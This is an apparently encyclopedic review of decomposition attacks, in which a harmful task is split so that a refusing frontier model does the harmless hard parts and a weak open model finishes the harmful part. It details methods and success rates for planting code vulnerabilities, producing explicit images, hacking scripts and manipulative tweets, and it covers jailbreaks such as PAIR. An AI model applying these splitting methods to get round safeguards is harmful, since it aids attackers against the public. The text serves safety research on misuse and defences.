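# Misuse by splitting tasks between closed frontier models and weak open models

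## Closed models, open models and how each is judged safe

In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless, asks a language model for help with the parts, and combines the answers out of the model's view. One version pairs a strong commercial model, which would refuse the task as a whole, with a weaker model that runs on the attacker's own computer and refuses nothing. Since 2024, researchers have been measuring how much such a pair can do. Their results matter for decisions about releasing new models, because developers usually judge a model's safety by testing it alone.

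### Who holds the weights

Training a language model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a developer has to decide who gets them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options on a scale. Some developers keep a model wholly private. Others offer it through an app or an API, which lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the answers. In these cases the weights stay with the developer and the model counts as closed. An open-weight model, or open model for short, has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models open source, but most developers publish the weights without the training data and code.

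Without open weights, most universities and smaller companies could neither study a leading model closely nor build on it, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Users can also adapt an open model to a language that commercial developers neglect, or run it on their own machines when their data are too sensitive to send to another company. Still, the most capable current models, known as frontier models, are mostly closed, partly because a closed model is easier to guard.

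### Safeguards, and what a download leaves behind

Developers that keep a model's weights private can apply several safeguards. They start with refusal training. Usually, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they rated well, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. Developers also write attacks and train the model to withstand them. They add filters, which are separate programs that check what the user sends and what the model produces, and block anything that looks dangerous. They can also monitor how each account uses the service and close accounts that show a pattern of abuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, describe this layering as defence in depth, meaning that a request that gets past one safeguard may still be stopped by the next.

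Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers. A person who downloads an open model gets the weights, including the refusal training, but no filter checks the requests and there is no account to close. The refusal training also takes little effort to remove. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 report that safeguards on open models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them, but a determined attacker may have both. The attacker may not even need the skill, because one person can alter a model and pass the result on to many others, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer cannot see or reverse these changes. A company can repair a closed model for all its users at once, but it cannot repair the copies of published weights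 that people have saved.

Open models, as released, still refuse many harmful requests. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open models as their developers had released them, described in 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, concerning hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. It ran each request five times on every model in an environment cut off from the internet. On average, the models went along with the request in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five tries at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%. All these figures describe unaltered models, so they understate what someone can get from a copy whose refusals have been removed.

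### Two ways to pass

In a single-model assessment, evaluators test a model on its own to judge whether it is safe to release. A model can pass because it is unable to do the harmful task, however willing it is, or because it is able to but reliably refuses. Its filters and monitoring count as part of the refusal.

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers have to get past its refusals, which would otherwise hide what it can do. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open models since 2019. It altered the models as an attacker might and found that even the altered versions did not reach the level of capability it classes as high, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. The case for releasing gpt-oss could therefore hold even if someone removed the models' refusals.

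Showing that a model will refuse harmful requests takes a different kind of evidence. According to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models could give meaningful help with biological weapons. The safety of such models then depends on how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should withhold.

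How well safeguards resist jailbreaking varies a good deal between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading closed models to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 1.4%, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about three times in four if the attempts were independent and nobody closed the account, which is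 one reason developers watch accounts as well as single requests.

A closed model also has to be useful, because one that refused every request would be safe but have no customers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. A frontier model judged safe because it refuses harmful requests will therefore still help almost anyone with almost any request that looks innocent.

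For an open model only inability will do, because its developer cannot rely on refusals that a user can strip out. Tse and colleagues draw the practical consequence in their framework, which the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote together. They argue that a closed model can tolerate a higher risk threshold, because safeguards and restricted access absorb some of the danger, and that developers should set the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively for open releases. Bengio and colleagues reason along similar lines in the 2026 report: where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. (They also discuss marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible.)

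A developer that publishes its small models and sells access to its strong ones relies on both kinds of evidence. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss and its guarded closed models. This is reasonable if the small models are still too weak to be dangerous.

### How far behind open models are

By the end of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each leading open model of 3 December on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Laboratories may have had stronger models in private for longer, as Raschka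 notes, but an outside attacker cannot use those.

Other measures give similar lags. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One plausible explanation is that some public questions end up in training data and raise the scores of models trained on them. If so, the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

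These comparisons concern the largest open models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run. The open model in a two-model attack can be much smaller. A model with around 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) will run on a single consumer graphics card, at least when compressed. Models of this size improved sharply in the second half of 2026.

The newest of them is Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at each step, which keeps it fast on modest hardware. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that it runs in 18 gigabytes of memory and scores 25 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests maintained by the firm Artificial Analysis. That is three points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a closed model below the company's flagship, and five points above Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba's small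 open model from August. 凤凰网科技's *性能越级千亿模型，阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) summarises Alibaba's own tests, in which the new model also beat a sibling with about 100 billion parameters at software engineering, writing whole code repositories and medical reasoning. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* describes running it at home on two older gaming cards, the smaller of which has 12 gigabytes of memory.

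Parameter count alone is a poor guide to a model's ability. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) gave Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B a score of 6 on the Intelligence Index and K2 Horizon MoVA, a 36-billion-parameter model, a score of 14. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B had scored 11, a record for open models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters at a time. Within two days, Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model in the same category, more than doubled that record.

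"Weak" is thus a relative word, and the models it refers to change every few months. A model that counts as weak beside Claude Fable 5.2 might have counted as a frontier model in the summer of 2026. Scores also change when the tests do. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* records a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B on one version of the Intelligence Index, the best result among 135 small open models, whose median was 9. By December the same model had a score of 20 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. A model that trails the frontier can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that GLM 5.3, a larger open model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

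When an open model is judged safe because it cannot do a harmful task, that judgment covers only what the model can do by itself. Its weights stay the same after publication unless someone retrains them, but the closed models its user can consult keep getting better. Those closed models are judged safe because they refuse harmful requests, though they still answer harmless ones from the same user. Judging each model separately therefore does not show whether the two are safe when used together.

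## What it means to split a harmful task between two models

A strong closed model may be able to do a harmful task but refuse it, while a weak open model attempts the task but fails. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how an attacker could exploit this difference, and shows that pairs of models succeed at several harmful tasks far more often than either model alone.

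### The threat model

Jones and colleagues present their threat model, a description of what an attacker wants and can do, as a game played in turns. The attacker, or adversary, has a set of models, M, and wants a harmful output, such as working malicious software. A test r gives r(o) = 1 if an output o is what the adversary wanted and r(o) = 0 if it is not. On each turn the adversary reads the transcript, which lists every model used so far with its prompt and output, then chooses the next model and writes the next prompt. The adversary wins as soon as an output passes the test, and loses after N turns without success.

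The transcript before turn n is τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}, where m is a model, x a prompt and o an output. The adversary is a function a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ), and the new output is oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). If M contains only one model, or several copies of the same model, the game reduces to the usual question of whether someone can misuse that model. A second model helps the adversary only if it can do something that the first cannot do or refuses to do.

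In the published version of the paper, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) added a definition of safety. A model is safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish the task on its own, whether because it refuses or is unable to. The adversary may still accomplish the task by combining two models that are each safe in this sense.

This definition of misuse is only meaningful if the adversary's own abilities are limited. An adversary that could already write the malicious program could paste it into a prompt and ask a model to repeat it, and the output would pass the test. Every model that can copy text would then count as open to misuse, and a combination of models could be no worse than a single one. Jones and colleagues therefore assume a bounded adversary, one that cannot produce the harmful output unaided. They think this describes real attackers in two situations. The first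 is automated misuse, where the attacker has to fix a strategy in advance and cannot help with each case. The second is when models become better than people at a task, so no human attacker could do it alone. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

A simple way to build such an adversary is to use a weak model. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a small open model such as Qwen2.5-7B splits the task into parts, sends each part to a stronger model and assembles the answers. The small model usually can't answer the harmful question on its own, though the experimenters may know the answer.

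### Hard parts and harmful parts

According to Jones and colleagues, many harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless to ask for and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the hard part to the frontier model and the harmful part to the weak one. In one task, the frontier model draws a realistic, innocent scene and the weak model edits it into an explicit one. The attacker uses both because the weak model draws realistic scenes badly and the frontier model refuses to draw explicit ones.

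If a part of the task is both hard and harmful, the frontier model refuses it and the weak model fails at it, so the attacker has to split that part again. If no split separates the difficulty from the harm, using both models works no better than using either one alone. How much this kind of misuse matters therefore depends on how many dangerous tasks can be divided into parts that are each either easy or harmless, which is an empirical question.

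A part counts as harmless if it looks harmless to someone who sees nothing else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that this is a low bar, because an attacker can withhold the context a model needs to judge whether a use is harmful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, applies this definition. A language model split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. Three safety classifiers then judged every part without seeing the original task or the neighbouring parts, and people checked a sample of 150.

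Either a person or a model can split the task. Jones and colleagues call it manual decomposition when a person notices a natural way to divide a type of task and chooses that division in advance. The frontier model first produces something complicated but harmless, and the weak model then alters it. The same two-step plan works for every task of that type.

When a task has no obvious division, the weak model can propose one, a method called automated decomposition. The weak model reads the harmful task and suggests three related but harmless tasks, which the frontier model solves. The weak model then attempts the original task with the three solutions in its prompt as references. "Splitting" is a loose word for this, because the solutions may serve as worked examples rather than as pieces of the final result.

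Both methods follow a fixed plan. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the plan can change during the work. An open model, the orchestrator, holds the goal and works on the task itself. When it gets stuck, it sends a narrow question to a frontier model, the consultant, then checks the answer and continues. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the consultant with no record of earlier questions. The paper calls this capability laundering. It is still a decomposition attack, but nobody has to plan the parts in advance because the orchestrator discovers them as it works. The consultant may refuse, since a badly phrased question can reveal its purpose.

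### Harmless pieces from a single model

The idea is older than the two-model version. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a user can ask one model for several permissible pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. They named such requests mosaic prompts. If w is the forbidden text, e₁ to eₙ are permissible pieces and S is the structure that joins them, then w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}). A filter checks each piece without access to S or the other pieces. The paper credits Isaac Asimov in a footnote for describing a loophole in his laws of robotics that lets several robots poison someone together by each performing an act that seems innocent.

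The same paper contains a better-known argument about filters. By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is harmful, but a filter could still be right about almost every program it checks. The mosaic argument does not depend on filters making mistakes, because a filter that judged every output correctly would still let all the pieces through.

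Its weak point is that the user must already know S. Glukhov and colleagues give an extreme case. A model will supply the letters of the alphabet, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but the user gains nothing because only someone who already knows the text can put them in order. The same difficulty led Jones and colleagues to the bounded adversary. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the argument, allows the pieces to come from several publicly available models. Jones and colleagues go further by letting a weak model work out the split and carry out openly harmful parts, so the attacker needs to know less and not every piece has to be permissible.

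### Measuring what the answers give away

Counting harmful answers does not measure the danger when no single answer is harmful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants to force a particular forbidden output from the model, and scores 1 if the output belongs to the forbidden set and 0 otherwise. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden, whether or not any one output is forbidden, so its score depends on how its beliefs change.

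They measure the change with a quantity called impermissible information leakage. Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer of a harmful question before consulting the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

For example, if a question has four possible answers and the attacker starts with a pure guess, p_before is 0.25. If p_after is 0.60 after a few harmless-looking questions, the leakage is 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.25), or about 0.53 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If the attacker had become certain, the leakage would have been 1.39 nats.

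The leakage measure multiplies the logarithm by p_after because the logarithm alone, though more familiar, depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both would score 2.20. But after the first rise the attacker almost knows the answer, while after the second the attacker still gives it less than a one per cent chance. Multiplying by p_after gives a leakage of 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

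Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public dataset used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. The strong model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that they placed behind filters as a developer would. A much smaller model attacked it by sending at most six questions, in two rounds of three, so that the second round could build on the answers from the first. For comparison, the researchers also used the same small models to run PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works as a jailbreak.

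| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology (nats) | Leakage, chemistry (nats) | Filter flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more in every row and set off the filters less often. Three of the four differences in leakage were statistically significant; the exception was Mistral on chemistry (p = 0.32). For the published version, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with four strong models, three attacking models and 744 questions, which now included cybersecurity. Decomposition again leaked more on average, even against a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous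 knowledge.

When splitting failed, it was often because the small model left out something its question referred to, such as a piece of code, and the strong model could only reply that there was no code. Other failures came from questions with a single fact as the answer. These couldn't be split, so the small model repeated the forbidden question.

These figures do not show that anyone could do something dangerous, because picking the right answer from four is much easier than carrying out a plan, and the experts behind WMDP did not regard its questions as explicitly dangerous. The measure also uses the small model's predictions before the attack as its baseline, so any benefit the small model would have gained from working through smaller questions on its own counts as leakage from the strong model. Jones and colleagues control for this by running the same split with one model for every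 part.

### Why limiting leakage costs usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that guarantees the expected leakage from an answer stays below a cap ε, whatever the attacker asks and for every set of prior beliefs the attacker might plausibly hold. The model returns its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. An empty reply leaks nothing, so the expected leakage shrinks in proportion to t. The developer sets t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage that any question could cause. But an empty reply is also useless to an honest user, so the model's average usefulness falls to a fraction t of its original level.

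With a cap of 0.1 nats and a worst case of 0.5 nats, the model would answer one question in five. But leakage adds up when an attacker asks several questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that total leakage over k questions can be as high as k times the cap, plus a further amount if the answers depend on one another. Even ignoring that further amount, the model could answer only one question in thirty to keep the total for six questions within 0.1 nats.

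They also prove a limit for every mechanism that respects the cap, including any that might do better than random silence. They assume that honest users also want information, and measure the benefit to them in nats. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts from an answer. The first is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful question. The second is whatever the reply teaches about harmless answers to the harmful question. If the honest user needs almost the same knowledge as the attacker, the first amount is close to zero and the user can learn little more than ε. Researchers developing defences against an attack would therefore lose the most.

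The proof shows that a trade-off exists but not how large it is. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real service without knowing what attackers already believe. The proof also concerns mechanisms that take into account the request and the answer but not who is asking, so it leaves open whether a developer could give fuller answers to users it has reason to trust.

### How it differs from a jailbreak

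In a jailbreak, the guarded frontier model itself produces the harmful output, so in the notation of Jones and colleagues, some output o from that model has r(o) = 1. In a decomposition attack, every output from the frontier model has r(o) = 0, and only the weak model's final output has r(o) = 1. Their threat model covers both attacks because it allows either model to produce the harmful output. A definition of decomposition attacks therefore has to add the condition that no output from the frontier model has r(o) = 1.

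A developer who finds a jailbreak can train the model to refuse that kind of request or block that kind of output. Even perfect refusals, which would end jailbreaking, would not stop a decomposition attack, because the frontier model gives no answer that it should have refused when each is judged on its own. Jones and colleagues did not try every jailbreak, though, and they expect that good ones would beat their pairs of models on some tasks. Splitting becomes more attractive as jailbreaks become harder, and in July 2026 they were already harder for the two closed models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests.

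The boundary is less clear in practice. PAIR is a jailbreaking method, but Glukhov and colleagues found that some of its prompts drew replies that the filters passed as safe and from which the attacking model still learned the answer. Judging only the outputs would count those attempts as failures, even though they leaked the answer.

Unlike attacks that split a request within one conversation, a decomposition attack keeps the parts in separate conversations and joins them elsewhere. Within one conversation, some attackers begin with innocent questions and escalate gradually, and others break up a forbidden phrase and have the model put it back together. In both cases the model has access to the earlier messages and must eventually produce something harmful, which an output filter can catch.

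When a task is split, the weak model reads the frontier model's answers in its prompt, but its weights stay the same, so the attacker has to query the frontier model again for the next task. An attacker can instead train an open model on a frontier model's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, by Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues, describes the aim as an open model that is both willing and strong. After training, the attacker no longer needs the frontier model, so closing their account doesn't stop them from using the open one.

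### Cases near the boundary

A search engine also turns a prompt into an output, so it could belong to M without any change to the mathematics. But it does not refuse the whole task while helping with the parts, so it is more useful as a point of comparison. The uplift from a frontier model is what the attacker gains over the best alternative. If the weak model does as well with a search engine as with the frontier model, the uplift is zero even though the attack succeeds. Showing that a pair beats each of its members does not rule this out. Russinovich and colleagues come closer to ruling it out, because they give the orchestrator the same tools with and without the consultant. They therefore don't credit the consultant with improvement that comes from the tools alone.

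A person with a textbook can also gather harmless pieces and combine them to do harm, as people could long before language models existed. This is not a decomposition attack, because no model takes part. If the person uses a frontier model instead of the textbook, it is a decomposition attack with the person as orchestrator. How much the frontier model helps depends on the person. It may only save time for an expert who knows S, and a beginner may not know which questions to ask it. An open model could help the beginner by proposing the questions and doing the part that the frontier model refuses, if it is good enough at both.

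The threat model doesn't require open weights, so it also covers pairs of closed models. Jones and colleagues paired Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, with the stronger Claude 3 Opus to write hacking scripts. The pair succeeded in 13% of cases and Haiku alone in 11%, a difference within the margin of error. Even this result depended on Haiku answering some requests that Opus refused. Whichever closed model gets the harmful part can refuse it, and its developer can see the request and close the account, which an open model's developer can't do.

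## The first experiments: a refusing model paired with a willing one

In April and May 2024, Jones and colleagues tested pairs of models on four tasks: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. For the three text tasks, the frontier models came from Anthropic's Claude 3 family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from weakest to strongest). The weak models were Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral 8x7B. For images, the researchers paired OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator.

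These models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about the pairs available in late 2026. Later studies adopted much of the experimental design and tried to fix its weaknesses.

### Why there are two baselines

The experiments compare each pair with two simpler methods. In the first, one model gets a single prompt asking for the whole task. In the second, the attacker splits the task exactly as for the pair but gives every part to the same model.

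The second baseline matters because splitting can help by itself. A model that first works through some related problems may do better than one that answers straight away, even if no other model takes part. The pair's advantage over a single prompt is therefore a sum of two effects:

pair − one prompt = (split on one model − one prompt) + (pair − split on one model).

The first bracket is the effect of splitting the task. The second is the effect of adding another model, so only the second is evidence about combining models. But an attacker who had only the weak model would use whichever of its two methods worked better, so the practical gain from adding a frontier model is the pair's success rate minus the higher of the two baselines.

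### Code with a planted flaw

The attacker in this task wants a program that does its job but contains a hidden vulnerability, perhaps to slip into a public software project and exploit later. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced university class, with three possible vulnerabilities for each, for a total of 300 cases. The frontier model in each pair wrote an ordinary program, and the weak model then altered it. GPT-4 judged the results, counting a program as a success only if it worked as written and contained the vulnerability in exploitable form.

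| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 25.3 ± 2.5 |
| Split on itself | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 17.0 ± 2.2 | 16.3 ± 2.1 |
| With Haiku | 11.0 ± 1.8 | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 42.0 ± 2.8 | 24.3 ± 2.5 |
| With Sonnet | 8.0 ± 1.6 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 39.3 ± 2.8 | 40.0 ± 2.8 | 29.7 ± 2.6 |
| With Opus | 10.0 ± 1.7 | 4.0 ± 1.1 | 42.7 ± 2.9 | 49.7 ± 2.9 | 31.3 ± 2.7 |

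The figures are percentages of the 300 cases, and the spread given with each is one standard deviation. If two rates near 40% differ by less than about 8 points, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. In the single-prompt baseline, Sonnet, Opus and Haiku all scored 0%. In the other baseline, where each model split the task and did all the parts itself, Haiku scored 3.0% and the other two scored 0%.

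The clearest result comes from pairing Llama 2 70B with Opus. Alone, Llama 2 70B almost always failed and Opus always did, but together they succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Splitting the task accounts for almost none of this improvement, since Llama 2 70B succeeded in only 3.3% of cases when it altered programs it had written itself.

Mistral 7B had the highest success rate, 49.7% when paired with Opus, but it already succeeded 24.3% of the time alone, so it was hardly safe in the sense that Jones and colleagues defined in 2025. Its result shows that a frontier model can make an unsafe model more useful to an attacker, which is a different claim from the one in the paper's title.

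Mixtral gained little. Its score rose from 25.3% to 31.3% with Opus, a difference that could be chance, and with Haiku it did no better than alone. The practical gain from Opus is those 6 points, because someone with only Mixtral would use whichever method worked better. The gain over the second baseline is larger, at 15 points, because Mixtral got worse when it altered its own programs.

To check that the frontier models were refusing and the weak ones were not, the researchers counted any output that did not begin like a Python script as a refusal. Sonnet and Opus refused every time, Haiku refused 99.7% of direct requests, and the two Mistral AI models almost never refused. The Llama models refused more often than the Mistral models. Llama 2 70B refused 46.3% of direct requests. Llama 2 13B refused 97.3% of them, and 83.7% of requests to alter a program from Opus. The experiment used the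 Llama models as Meta had released them, so an attacker who first removed their refusals might have done better.

A weakness of the grading is that GPT-4 read the programs but nobody ran them. Jones and colleagues agree that security professionals would have been better judges, but they had 12,000 outputs to grade, and some of the researchers struggled to tell whether a program was correct without a model's help. They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and pairs equally. They also kept GPT-4 out of the models under test, because language models tend to favour their own writing. They point out that the weak model writes the final version with or without a partner.

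That last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because the weak model's final version in a pair may keep much of the frontier model's program, and a judge that scored tidy code as correct would then favour the pair. Such a bias could explain Mixtral's 6 points, but hardly a jump from 3.3% to 42.7%. The test also doesn't measure whether a person reviewing the program would notice the flaw, which would matter to an attacker.

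Later work improved the grading. Russinovich and colleagues used security benchmarks in which software checks whether an attack works. Kaunismaa and colleagues still needed a model as judge. They found 88% agreement between the judge and human experts, but the judge caught only about half of the mistakes they had planted.

### Images, scripts and tweets

The other three tasks gave the following success rates, again in per cent.

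| Task | Weak model | Frontier model | One prompt to weak model | Weak model split on itself | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 2.0 | 14.0 ± 3.5 |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 4.6 |
| Images, yoga | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 ± 3.2 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |
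| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.3 ± 1.3 | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 5.4 ± 2.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 ± 2.7 | 8.5 ± 2.4 | 21.5 ± 3.6 |
| Tweets, one user | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 ± 2.9 | 68.0 ± 2.7 | 71.7 ± 2.6 |
| Tweets, two users at once | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 25.3 ± 2.5 | 33.7 ± 2.7 |

Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves instead of relying on GPT-4, and they cite the image results in defence of GPT-4's judgement. They labelled the images in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one. An image counted as a success if it was high quality, showed the right activity and was explicit. Each group had 100 descriptions. DALL-E 3 alone never succeeded more than 1% of the time, and it has no second baseline because it could not edit images at the time. The pairs beat both baselines in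 every group by more than chance would easily explain, and neither model could do much alone.

The labelling was probably not fully blind. The images Stable Diffusion made alone looked less realistic, so the researchers could often have guessed which ones came from a pair of models. Still, noticing differences in image quality is part of the labeller's job.

For hacking scripts, the weak model chose the related harmless tasks itself (automated decomposition). With help from Opus, Mixtral's successes doubled from 14 to 28 of the 130 tasks. This gain is probably real. Splitting alone did not cause it, because Mixtral managed only 11 successes when it solved the related tasks itself. Mistral 7B went from 3 successes to 8 with its best partner, Sonnet, too small a change to rule out chance. The experiment excluded the Llama models because the frontier models' solutions were too long for their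 prompts.

Haiku refused 85% of direct requests for hacking scripts, but only 55% when it was also given solutions to related tasks. When Haiku handled both the related tasks and the final script, it succeeded in 10.8% of cases, more than any pair that used Mistral 7B for the final script. An attacker with Mistral 7B could therefore have done better by using Haiku for everything, but would have had to show Anthropic the harmful request. This advantage appears in the second baseline, where one model does both steps, because Haiku succeeded in only 3.8% of cases with a single prompt.

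Claude 3 Opus also wrote the list of hacking tasks, although it refused 98.5% of them when asked to carry them out. Jones and colleagues used machine-written tasks because they could find no existing dataset for the misuse they were studying, and because they could easily adjust the difficulty. They concede that the tasks are somewhat less varied than people would have written, but argue that if the tasks were nearly identical, success rates would cluster near 0% or 100%, and many fall well between. This shows that the tasks differ in difficulty, but it doesn't show that they resemble what attackers want. The tasks may also be biased, because a model may tend to write questions that it or related models can answer well, which would help the pairs that contain a Claude model.

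*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) raises a more serious objection. It reports that later frontier models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. If a frontier model will do a task when asked, an attacker has no reason to split it. Wording may be part of the explanation. The 2024 prompts for code and scripts openly stated a malicious purpose, so the near-total refusals by Opus and Sonnet apply to requests phrased that way. Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set of questions, keeping only those that a frontier model refused and weak models usually got wrong.

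The tweet experiment is the furthest from real harm. The attacker had to write three tweets that would engage a given user and worsen that user's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the user, predicting the reaction from the account's past tweets. The 100 accounts were themselves fake and belonged to a Russian disinformation operation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is entirely synthetic, but argue that an actual attacker would follow the same steps. That is a fair description of the attack, but the results show only that a pair of models can write tweets that GPT-4 predicts will work.

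The second baseline also changes the conclusion most in this experiment. With one user, Mistral 7B went from 47.3% with a single prompt to 71.7% when paired with Opus, a gain of 24.4 points. But it reached 68.0% by splitting the task and doing every part itself, so Opus added only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. With two users to influence at once, splitting added 7.6 points and Opus a further 8.4. Jones and colleagues report that the benefit of combining models grows from 5% to 33% when the task gets harder, but those are increases relative to the second baseline. In percentage points, the benefit grows from 3.7 to 8.4. Harder tasks may plausibly leave more room for a frontier model to help, but two simulated conditions are weak evidence for this.

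### Does success grow with both models' strength?

Jones and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that pairs succeed more often as either model gets stronger, and their prediction that the risk will keep growing as better models replace the ones they tested.

Four of the five weak models wrote flawed code most successfully with Opus, the strongest frontier model. The exception, Llama 2 7B, did about equally well with Haiku, the weakest. Averaged over all five, however, the success rate was 23.7% with both Haiku and Sonnet, and only rose to 27.5% with Opus. On hacking scripts, Mixtral scored 17.7% with Haiku, 16.2% with Sonnet and 21.5% with Opus, but these differences are within the margin of error. Jones and colleagues count the results as support for the claim that stronger frontier models raise the success rate, while noting that the differences for Mistral 7B are also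 within the margin of error.

Perhaps the trend was weak because the harmless part was too easy. If Haiku could already write most of the ordinary programs, a stronger model had little to add. The rise might be steeper on tasks that only the strongest frontier models can help with.

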